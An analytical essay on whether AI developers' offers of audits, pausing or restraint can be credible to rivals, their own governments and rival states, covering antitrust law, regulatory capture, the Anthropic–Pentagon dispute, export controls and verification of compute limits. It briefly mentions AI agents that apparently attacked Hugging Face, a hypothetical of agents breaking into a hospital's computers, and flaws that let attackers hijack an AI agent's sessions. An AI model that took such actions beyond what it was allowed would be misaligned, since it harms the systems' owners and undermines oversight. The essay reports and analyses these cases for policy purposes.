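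A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. An AI developer would be making a similar argument if it told a court that competition was making its industry unsafe.

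Antitrust law also discourages the conditional offers that make restraint less risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival hadn't agreed to anything. An AI developer's offer to delay its model if a rival does the same has a similar structure. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a sincere chief executive to speak vaguely about pacing, and rivals couldn't tell this from the vagueness of an insincere one.

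A developer can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, and a rival may independently choose to do the same. Developers can also usually test each other's models and develop common safety standards, as long as they don't use the meetings to settle launch dates or prices. American companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, even if they would profit from it. OpenAI could act on its charter clause by choosing on its own to stop competing, but an agreement with the leading developer to do so would need close legal scrutiny, and a merger could need approval.

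*Coordinated Pausing* identifies antitrust law as one of the obstacles to its scheme, so the problem is real, but it is also a convenient excuse. A rival can test the excuse by asking what the developer has done to get permission. The Justice Department will review a proposed arrangement and say whether it currently intends to bring a challenge. Private parties could still sue, and losing such a case can mean paying three times the damages, so a developer might reasonably ask Congress for an exemption as well. Either request would require the developer to write down what it was willing to agree to. A company that hoped antitrust law would keep it from having to slow down would rather avoid doing so.

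## How does a developer's own government read such offers?

An official who receives an audit offer can do something a rival company can't, which is to propose a law that makes the audit compulsory. Developers know this, so the official has to consider what an offer might do to the chances of legislation, as well as whether the developer would keep its terms. Three readings are common, and each makes different predictions:

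- The developer is sincere. It will keep the offer open even when nobody is threatening to legislate, and it won't much mind a law that requires the same of everyone.
- The developer wants to forestall a law. It will offer more when legislation looks likely and less once the danger has passed, and it will ask officials to accept its voluntary scheme in place of legal duties.
- The developer wants a law that burdens its competitors. It will ask the state to make its own existing practices compulsory, especially those that other companies would find expensive.

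More than one of these may be true. By the definition used here, a company that hosts auditors only to stop a bill in Congress is still sincere if it keeps to the terms. But an official who dropped the bill in return would remove the company's reason for hosting the auditors.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this kind of bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, polluters voluntarily clean up a little so that citizens no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a law. In American data, firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had gained members, which suggests that they were responding to the threat of regulation. Suppose a law would cost a developer 10 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected loss is 5. An audit programme that costs 2 and cuts that chance to 20% lowers the total expected cost to 4, so the developer offers it. If an election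 then cuts the chance to 10% anyway, the programme can save at most 1, which is less than it costs, and the developer would do better to end it.

### Stigler's theory of capture

George Stigler's (1971) *The Theory of Economic Regulation* is the classic account of why a company might want regulation. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and benefit from it. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Each of these is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each voter very little, so the companies lobby hard while most voters never hear about it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since its creation in 1938.

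A compulsory audit could keep out competitors because much of its cost is fixed. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $10 million.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't address large rivals. If Anthropic already published most of what the law required, the law would burden it little and might burden a more secretive competitor a lot.

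An official learns little about a developer's sincerity when the developer supports a rule that requires what it already does. Support is better evidence when the rule would force the developer to change more than its rivals would. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, so it would have to change that arrangement if a law let the state choose and fund evaluators.

| What happens | Sincere | Forestalling law | Burdening competitors |
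|---|---|---|---|
| The threat of a law fades | Offer stays open | Offer shrinks | Lobbying for a law continues |
| A bill requires what the developer already does | Supports it or doesn't mind | Opposes it | Supports it |
| A bill requires the developer to change more than its rivals | May support it | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| A bill exempts small companies | Doesn't mind | Still opposes it | Tries to narrow the exemption |

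The companies' records are mixed. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked the state to limit penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and to drop a proposed new regulator. After legislators made several such changes, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic would have had little reason to help the weakened bill if it had wanted no law at all, though it might have done so only to burden its rivals.

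OpenAI came closer to forestalling regulation in August 2025, when it asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had a respectable argument, since overlapping rules waste effort, but its proposal would also have let a voluntary federal agreement substitute for a state law.

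Political donations are harder to fake than policy statements because they cost money and help elect people who will vote on legislation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a group set up in 2025 to oppose candidates it considers too keen on regulating AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent legislation, but it doesn't show whether the company wants safety rules for their own sake or because they would hurt competitors.

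### The access agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give access to major new models before and after release to the institute, which would suggest safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and neither company had to delay a model or act on the advice.

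California's legislature passed SB 1047 that same week. Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement and said it was important that such testing happen at the national level. A California official could reasonably have read this as an argument against the state's bill.

The following year was a fair test of the forestalling theory, because the threat of law faded and the companies could have lost interest. Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the agreements. Trump took office in January 2025, and in June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

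The testing continued anyway. The institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of a Claude model in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported similar work on its own safeguards.

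This is decent evidence that both companies were sincere about a modest offer. But it doesn't show that they sacrificed much, because a company benefits when government experts find security holes and report them privately. Neither company had to show what it would do if CAISI asked it to hold back a profitable model.

### The call to slow down and the White House accord

Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had responded to Amodei's September essay by rejecting new guardrails and saying that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His response didn't depend on whether Amodei was sincere, and a government that sees no need for restraint has little reason to investigate whether an offer of it is genuine.

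Two weeks later Trump accepted a different kind of offer. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", though it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Technical and operational controls on models, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
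2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but it would be much easier for an insincere company to accept. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. It asks whether controls function "as intended", so a company that intended little could pass. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, whereas the September pledge allowed evaluators to publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes well beyond the accord's terms, which a company could satisfy with something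 close to an ordinary consulting contract.

The six companies could have signed for different reasons. The accord suits a developer that wants to prevent legislation, because Trump praised the signatories for "tremendous self-policing" and said that the country shouldn't "stifle" AI. It could also suit one that hopes to shape a later law, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* notes that some provisions could eventually become binding. This fits Stigler's account of regulation that serves established firms, since the largest companies would be drafting practices that newcomers might later have to follow. But those companies also know the most about frontier models, and an official who shut them out would probably write worse rules.

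Other parts of the government were less willing to rely on self-policing. The day after the signing, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it wasn't a response to the accord. Unlike a voluntary auditor, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents.

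The FTC could also make public promises more credible. It has long treated broken promises to consumers as deception, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. If the agency took the same view of audit pledges, a developer that broke one would risk a legal penalty as well as embarrassment. An insincere developer would then be more reluctant to make a precise pledge, but a sincere one with careful lawyers might be too, as with antitrust law.

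### When the law requires what companies used to offer

Illinois, California and the European Union have each replaced part of the voluntary system, to very different degrees. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028, while using California's registry of certified evaluators is voluntary for developers.

The European Commission can examine general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, without an offer from the developer. Since August 2026 it has had powers to enforce the EU's rules on these models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or to source code, and can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

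Once every developer has to admit inspectors, doing so is no longer a signal, and whether officials end up better informed depends on how good the compulsory audit is. Suppose that audits are voluntary and half of all developers are sound. Suppose also that every sound developer and 40% of unsound ones invite the weaker audit from the earlier example, which passes 95% of sound developers and 70% of unsound ones. A developer that invites the audit and passes is then about 77% likely to be sound, a figure that reflects both the invitation and the audit result.

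If a law makes every developer undergo the same audit, the chance that a developer with a clean report is sound falls to 58%, as in the earlier example, because inviting the audit is no longer evidence of soundness. If the law requires the stronger audit instead, the chance rises to 83%. A legislature that makes a weak audit compulsory can therefore make a clean report less informative. The law might still be right, because it also covers unsound developers that would never have volunteered, and a regulator can act on what auditors find at those developers.

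A developer can still signal sincerity by doing more than the law requires. Under an annual audit requirement, it could invite evaluators to stay all year, let them publish without its approval, or ask a regulator to choose them. Each would make an insincere developer more likely to be exposed, as the original offer did. Starting audits before the law requires them is weaker evidence, because an Illinois developer that hires auditors in 2027 may only be preparing for the requirement that begins in 2028.

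California's registry preserves more of the signal than a mandate would, because developers can still choose their evaluator. Once the state has certified several evaluators, a developer that picks an uncertified one will have to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as that METR or another specialist group hadn't applied for certification. But an official can at least compare the developer's choice with the certified evaluators.

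The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, was also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of sincerity because the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta's refusal is weak evidence of insincerity because Meta said the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty, and the company remained subject to the law.

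### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude shows what one developer did when its own government threatened to punish it for keeping a safety commitment. The dispute didn't involve an audit offer.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could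 do in surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

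Hegseth called Anthropic's position "corporate virtue-signaling" and said that its true aim was a veto over military operations. This doesn't match any of the three readings above, since it accuses the company of wanting power over the state. The Pentagon also complained about an offer that Anthropic presumably meant as a concession. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called to ask. A commander might well dislike having to call a supplier during an operation.

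The two courts that ruled on the dispute reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin wrote that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust". She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

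On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

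The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic being dishonest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. Michael similarly told CNBC in November that weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain, so a company that forbids weapons development is a risk to it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The more sincere Anthropic seemed about its limits, the less the Pentagon could expect it to give way, which is a drawback for a customer that wants no restrictions.

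The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

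### Did Anthropic pay a real price?

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could eliminate half to all of its revenue from defence-related clients and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are the company's own forecasts, and it had a legal reason to make them large. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with a federal agency. But on 26 March Lin suspended the measures that were before her. In April the appeals court called the harm "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in November in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the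 largest share listing ever.

What Anthropic expected when it refused matters more than what it eventually lost. Hegseth had already named the penalty, but the company may have doubted that he would impose it, especially as he was also threatening to declare Claude essential to national security. Giving in would also have hurt the company, because Amodei had publicly argued for firm limits and many of his staff and customers presumably agreed with him.

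Suppose giving in would have done Anthropic 8 units of harm, through lost staff and reputation, and the full penalty would have done 30. A company that cared nothing for the restrictions would still refuse if it thought the chance of the penalty was below about 27%. A company that also valued the restrictions at 10 units would refuse if it thought the chance was below 60%. Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence of its commitment if it took the threat seriously, and much weaker evidence if it expected Hegseth to back down or the courts to stop him.

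Michael gave a less favourable explanation at the time, writing that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic did attract a lot of sympathy, but it could probably have gained good publicity with a smaller sacrifice, and once Hegseth set his deadline it could have signed, as he said other suppliers were willing to do. On balance, the episode should make an official more confident that Anthropic will keep a public commitment under pressure. It is less useful for predicting how the company will treat its evaluators, because Anthropic refused in order to keep control over how its model is used, whereas embedded evaluators require it to give up some control.

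Punishing a developer that kept a safety promise under pressure also makes it harder for the government to learn which others would. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of them may have had none, but since February any company that shares those concerns has had a strong reason not to mention them. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

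## Can a company's offer reassure a rival state?

A rival state has to consider whether a developer would be free to carry out its offer, as well as whether the developer wants to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving anyone outside the country access to its frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that officials' interpretation of US export rules also kept the company from offering the models to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, in the state-run China Daily). Even if Anthropic had sincerely promised a Chinese inspector access in May, it couldn't have kept the promise in June.

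An American developer that invites Chinese inspectors can therefore expect its own government to forbid the inspection. Like other offers that are likely to be rejected, the invitation would bring the developer credit for openness at little risk. A Chinese official could test whether the invitation is sincere by asking if the developer has applied for permission, just as a competitor could ask about antitrust clearance.

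A company also can't promise what its government will do with AI. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two restrictions on military use didn't bind the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. Even if a Chinese general were certain that Anthropic would never help build autonomous weapons, he or she would still know very little about whether the United States would build them.

Some Chinese analysts draw little distinction between company and state. In a Columbia University dissertation that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between Google DeepMind's capabilities and American state power. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It had no obvious military purpose, and DeepMind was a London laboratory, though its owner was American.

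The companies have since given these analysts better reasons. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to a US Senate committee for Anthropic that AI companies have a responsibility to put "America's national security first". Anthropic had already stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever in the world they were. This may be good policy for an American company, but it makes it hard for Anthropic to present itself to Beijing as neutral.

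Chinese observers notice when a company and its government disagree. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the dispute over Claude's military use. But Yang (2026), in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, also relayed Western reports that the US military had used Claude for operational support. A reader of both could conclude that Anthropic's intentions differ from the Pentagon's but that the US military gets Anthropic's capabilities anyway.

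### When the sender becomes too strong to punish

Patell and Guest wrote their paper about governments for this reason. They worry that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. It could then "trample" its adversaries, meaning threaten their survival.

In the model, sunk costs fail as an assurance, while a penalty for breaking a promise can control a state's behavior without revealing what it wants. In the earlier example, war harms each side by 10 and exploiting the advantage is worth 6 to an aggressive state, so a penalty of 6 is enough to stop it. Finding out what a state wants takes a much larger penalty. An aggressive state will reveal itself by refusing to make the promise only if the penalty is at least 16 and leaving its advantage unused hurts it by at least 10.

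The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough today may be too small by the time it's needed. Other countries punish a broken promise mainly by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation. A deposit could also become too small to deter a state from breaking its promise, since one worth 5% of a country's economy would be worth only 0.5% if AI made that economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or deposits of things AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

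### When the sender changes its aims

Even an accurate reading of a state's intentions can go out of date. Leaders lose elections, and the ones who stay may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They think an adversary might reasonably expect a state to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach, since no official has held that much power before.

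Suppose an adversary is 80% confident that a state is restrained today, and that a restrained state has a 10% chance each year of changing its aims. The adversary's confidence should fall to 72% after one year and about 47% after five. In the earlier example, an adversary that would lose 10 from war and 40 from betrayal needed to be at least 75% confident to hold off attacking. It could wait if it expected the other state to gain its advantage in six months, but not if it expected that to take a year.

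These figures assume that a state's aims only get worse. If an aggressive state had the same 10% chance of becoming restrained, confidence would fall to about 60% after five years. New evidence can also slow the decline, and Patell and Guest value regular diplomacy partly because it renews old assurances. A single grand gesture is less useful than regular diplomacy, especially from the United States, which holds a presidential election in any five-year period.

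The paper's appendix treats type shift, such as a restrained state turning aggressive, as undermining penalties as well as signals of intention. That seems too pessimistic about penalties. A penalty that would stop an aggressive state would also stop a restrained one that later turned aggressive, as long as its new leaders didn't want domination enough to accept the penalty and couldn't cancel it. Type shift mainly weakens assurances that depend on the good character of whoever is in charge.

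### Taking the option away

A state could try to make trampling impossible, whatever its power or aims. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, such as designing new weapons, or that have them but refuse to use them, even when their operators ask.

Neither version is close to ready. Dangerous capabilities tend to come with general ones, so developers would have to find and remove them. Refusals are unreliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily train them away. Harmless-looking research could also produce technology that an army uses without AI. A model might also help build a successor without these limits. A guarantee that passed from each model to the next would address this, but it would make the models harder to correct if their makers had chosen the wrong principles.

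Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an attack, or only outside an adversary's territory. The second kind is simpler, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Another idea is to shut down important assets, such as military data centres, automatically after a first strike. The nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly, since a complaint by one participant would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

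A state could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely and still be used. But a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

The United States could soon adopt less dramatic measures. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, and could stop the Defense Secretary from withholding details of secret AI weapons programmes from most of its members. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest think that each measure would probably not be enough alone, but that several together might reassure an adversary that already doubted whether a decisive advantage was possible.

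### Which of these results apply to companies?

| Result or measure | Does it apply to a company? |
|---|---|
| A rival may attack first because it fears betrayal | Not between companies, though a rival state might sabotage a company's data centres |
| Costs that fall equally on everyone can't reveal intentions | Only where a deceiver gains more from trust than a sincere company does |
| Power shift | Yes, if customers and courts can no longer afford to punish the company, although its own government probably still could |
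| Type shift | Yes, because owners, boards and chief executives change |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Only for the company's own models |
| War powers and limits on weapons | No |

A developer could act on one of the near-term proposals by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Foreign researchers could then test the public version of the model. But the specification wouldn't bind a government that had the weights, or one that bought a different model.

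### Coordinate with China, but stay ahead of it

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require Chinese cooperation. But he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In his November essay, Amodei again paired coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls", and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

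The two halves fit together from an American point of view. A developer can slow down without being overtaken only if it has a comfortable lead. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Export controls might also give China something to bargain for.

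The sequence looks worse from Beijing. If the controls worked, China would enter any negotiation further behind than it is now and would be relying on assurances from a stronger United States. This is the same power shift problem, and it resembles the complaint about the order of stages in the Baruch Plan. An offer might be easier to take seriously if it named the controls the United States would lift and what China would have to do in return. Anthropic couldn't make that offer, because the government sets the controls.

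The essay is still fairly good evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, because a company that wanted to lull China into slowing down would hardly have announced that it hoped to widen the gap. But announcing that hope also makes the offer less attractive to China.

Anthropic had taken this position before. On 14 May it published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that the company had advised tougher measures instead of dialogue. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in ChinAI, an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI, also criticized the company and compared its confidence on the subject to religious dogma.

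### How Chinese newspapers and scholars read the essay

The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, responded the day after the essay appeared. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial saw a hidden agenda in three of Amodei's proposals: the ban on chip sales, tighter security for model weights, and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). It accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate afterwards. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

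These words come from a newspaper editorial, not from President Xi, though several headlines attributed them to Beijing or China. The editorial shows what the party is content to see published. There was less official comment. Stan mentions a response from the commerce ministry. *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape and so a weak source, describes a foreign ministry post that called for an open approach to AI without "fear-mongering and confrontation".

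The Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed emphasised different motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to commerce, saying that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are taking business from companies like Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company becomes more valuable when people see it as strategic infrastructure. Three days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported a broader view among Chinese experts that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who didn't were both trying to contain China.

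China Daily was almost as hostile but left more room for a deal. It compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But it also wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed their planned talks on AI safety. Chinese standards officials have acknowledged that AI may develop beyond human control.

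Scholars at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance have read Anthropic's proposals more closely. They accurately described one proposal for a pause as a collective step that would need verification and the participation of both the United States and China. They also analyzed one of Amodei's policy essays and found that his proposals overlapped closely with the company's commercial interests. Both points can be true, and neither amounts to a claim that Anthropic was lying.

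All of this is public comment, much of it from people state newspapers chose to quote. A government that wanted an agreement might still let its newspapers attack the other side's opening position, so the articles are only modest evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private.

### The incident channel

The two governments' next steps suggest that the hostile articles reflected only part of their relationship on AI. Less than two weeks after the editorial, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Axios reported that the two sides had also agreed to a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

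The leaders of the United States and China had already put AI on the agenda of a summit in 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Setting up an incident channel requires little trust, so it reveals little about either side, though using it would reveal more. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the United States would have to decide whether to tell China before China found out on its own. Reporting the break-in promptly, despite the embarrassment, would be decent evidence of good faith. But the company would first have to tell its own government, and it might not immediately know that its agents were responsible. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents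 were probably behind it.

### What would an inspector have to establish?

An incident channel relies on each side to report honestly, but an agreement to limit AI would need inspectors to establish that the systems they know about are as described and that no secret ones exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for doing this when the party that might cheat is a well-funded government.

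When inspectors test a known model, they need to be sure it is the one in use. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed environment, which lets both sides approve the code without seeing each other's secrets. The inspectors could then check that the weights of the model they are testing match those of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined state, and that running a test securely does not improve the test itself.

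Inspectors could check known data centres by accounting for what the chips are used for each hour. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden training run would take 30 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 90% of the hours, the other 7.2 million a month would be enough to finish the run in a little over four months. To rule out a run completed within a year, they would have to account for about 96.5%.

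Confirming that much is difficult. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no such place exists yet. A cruder but perhaps more practical method is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can send out text but can't exchange the much larger quantities of data that training requires. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site but wouldn't need to see any code.

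Engineers have also proposed adding a tamper-proof processor to each chip to check what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Patell and Guest, drawing on later work by the designers, say the technology might take several years.

Secret systems are a harder problem. In the example, 10,000 hidden chips could complete the forbidden run in about four months, even if every declared chip was where it should be. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and developers can now spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they might confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, although a thief who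 extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help with both tasks.

Export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to admit inspectors. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, as Fortune noted. Inspectors couldn't track those chips without Chinese help, which the controls make harder to get.

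A company can do much more to help a rival state check declared AI work than to help it rule out secret work. It could keep records of chip use in a form that foreign inspectors might one day check, design its data centres so that visitors could count chips without seeing anything secret, or let a neutral evaluator confirm that a particular model was the one it had described. But Anthropic has no way to show that the US government or another American company isn't training something in secret, because only a government could open the whole country's data centres to inspection.

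### Safety work that rivals could share

The United States and China could work together on some of these methods before agreeing to any limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether joint research might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they judged verification research and shared protocols, meaning written rules and good practices, to be relatively safe areas.

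Verification research is fairly safe because it mostly confirms claims that both sides already know about. A tool for checking how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to make anyone's model more capable. One side could still build in a hidden flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool if they develop it jointly.

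Protocols carry even less risk because they record what both sides already know, although governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves. The new channel needs a shared definition of an "AI incident", and that would be a sensible place to start. Without one, each government could decide that its own accidents didn't count as incidents.

Joint testing is riskier. Evaluators have techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. Tests of hacking or weapons skills might also expose national secrets, though tests for false or biased content probably wouldn't. Shared computing facilities could help researchers in both countries, but either side could use them to build something dangerous.

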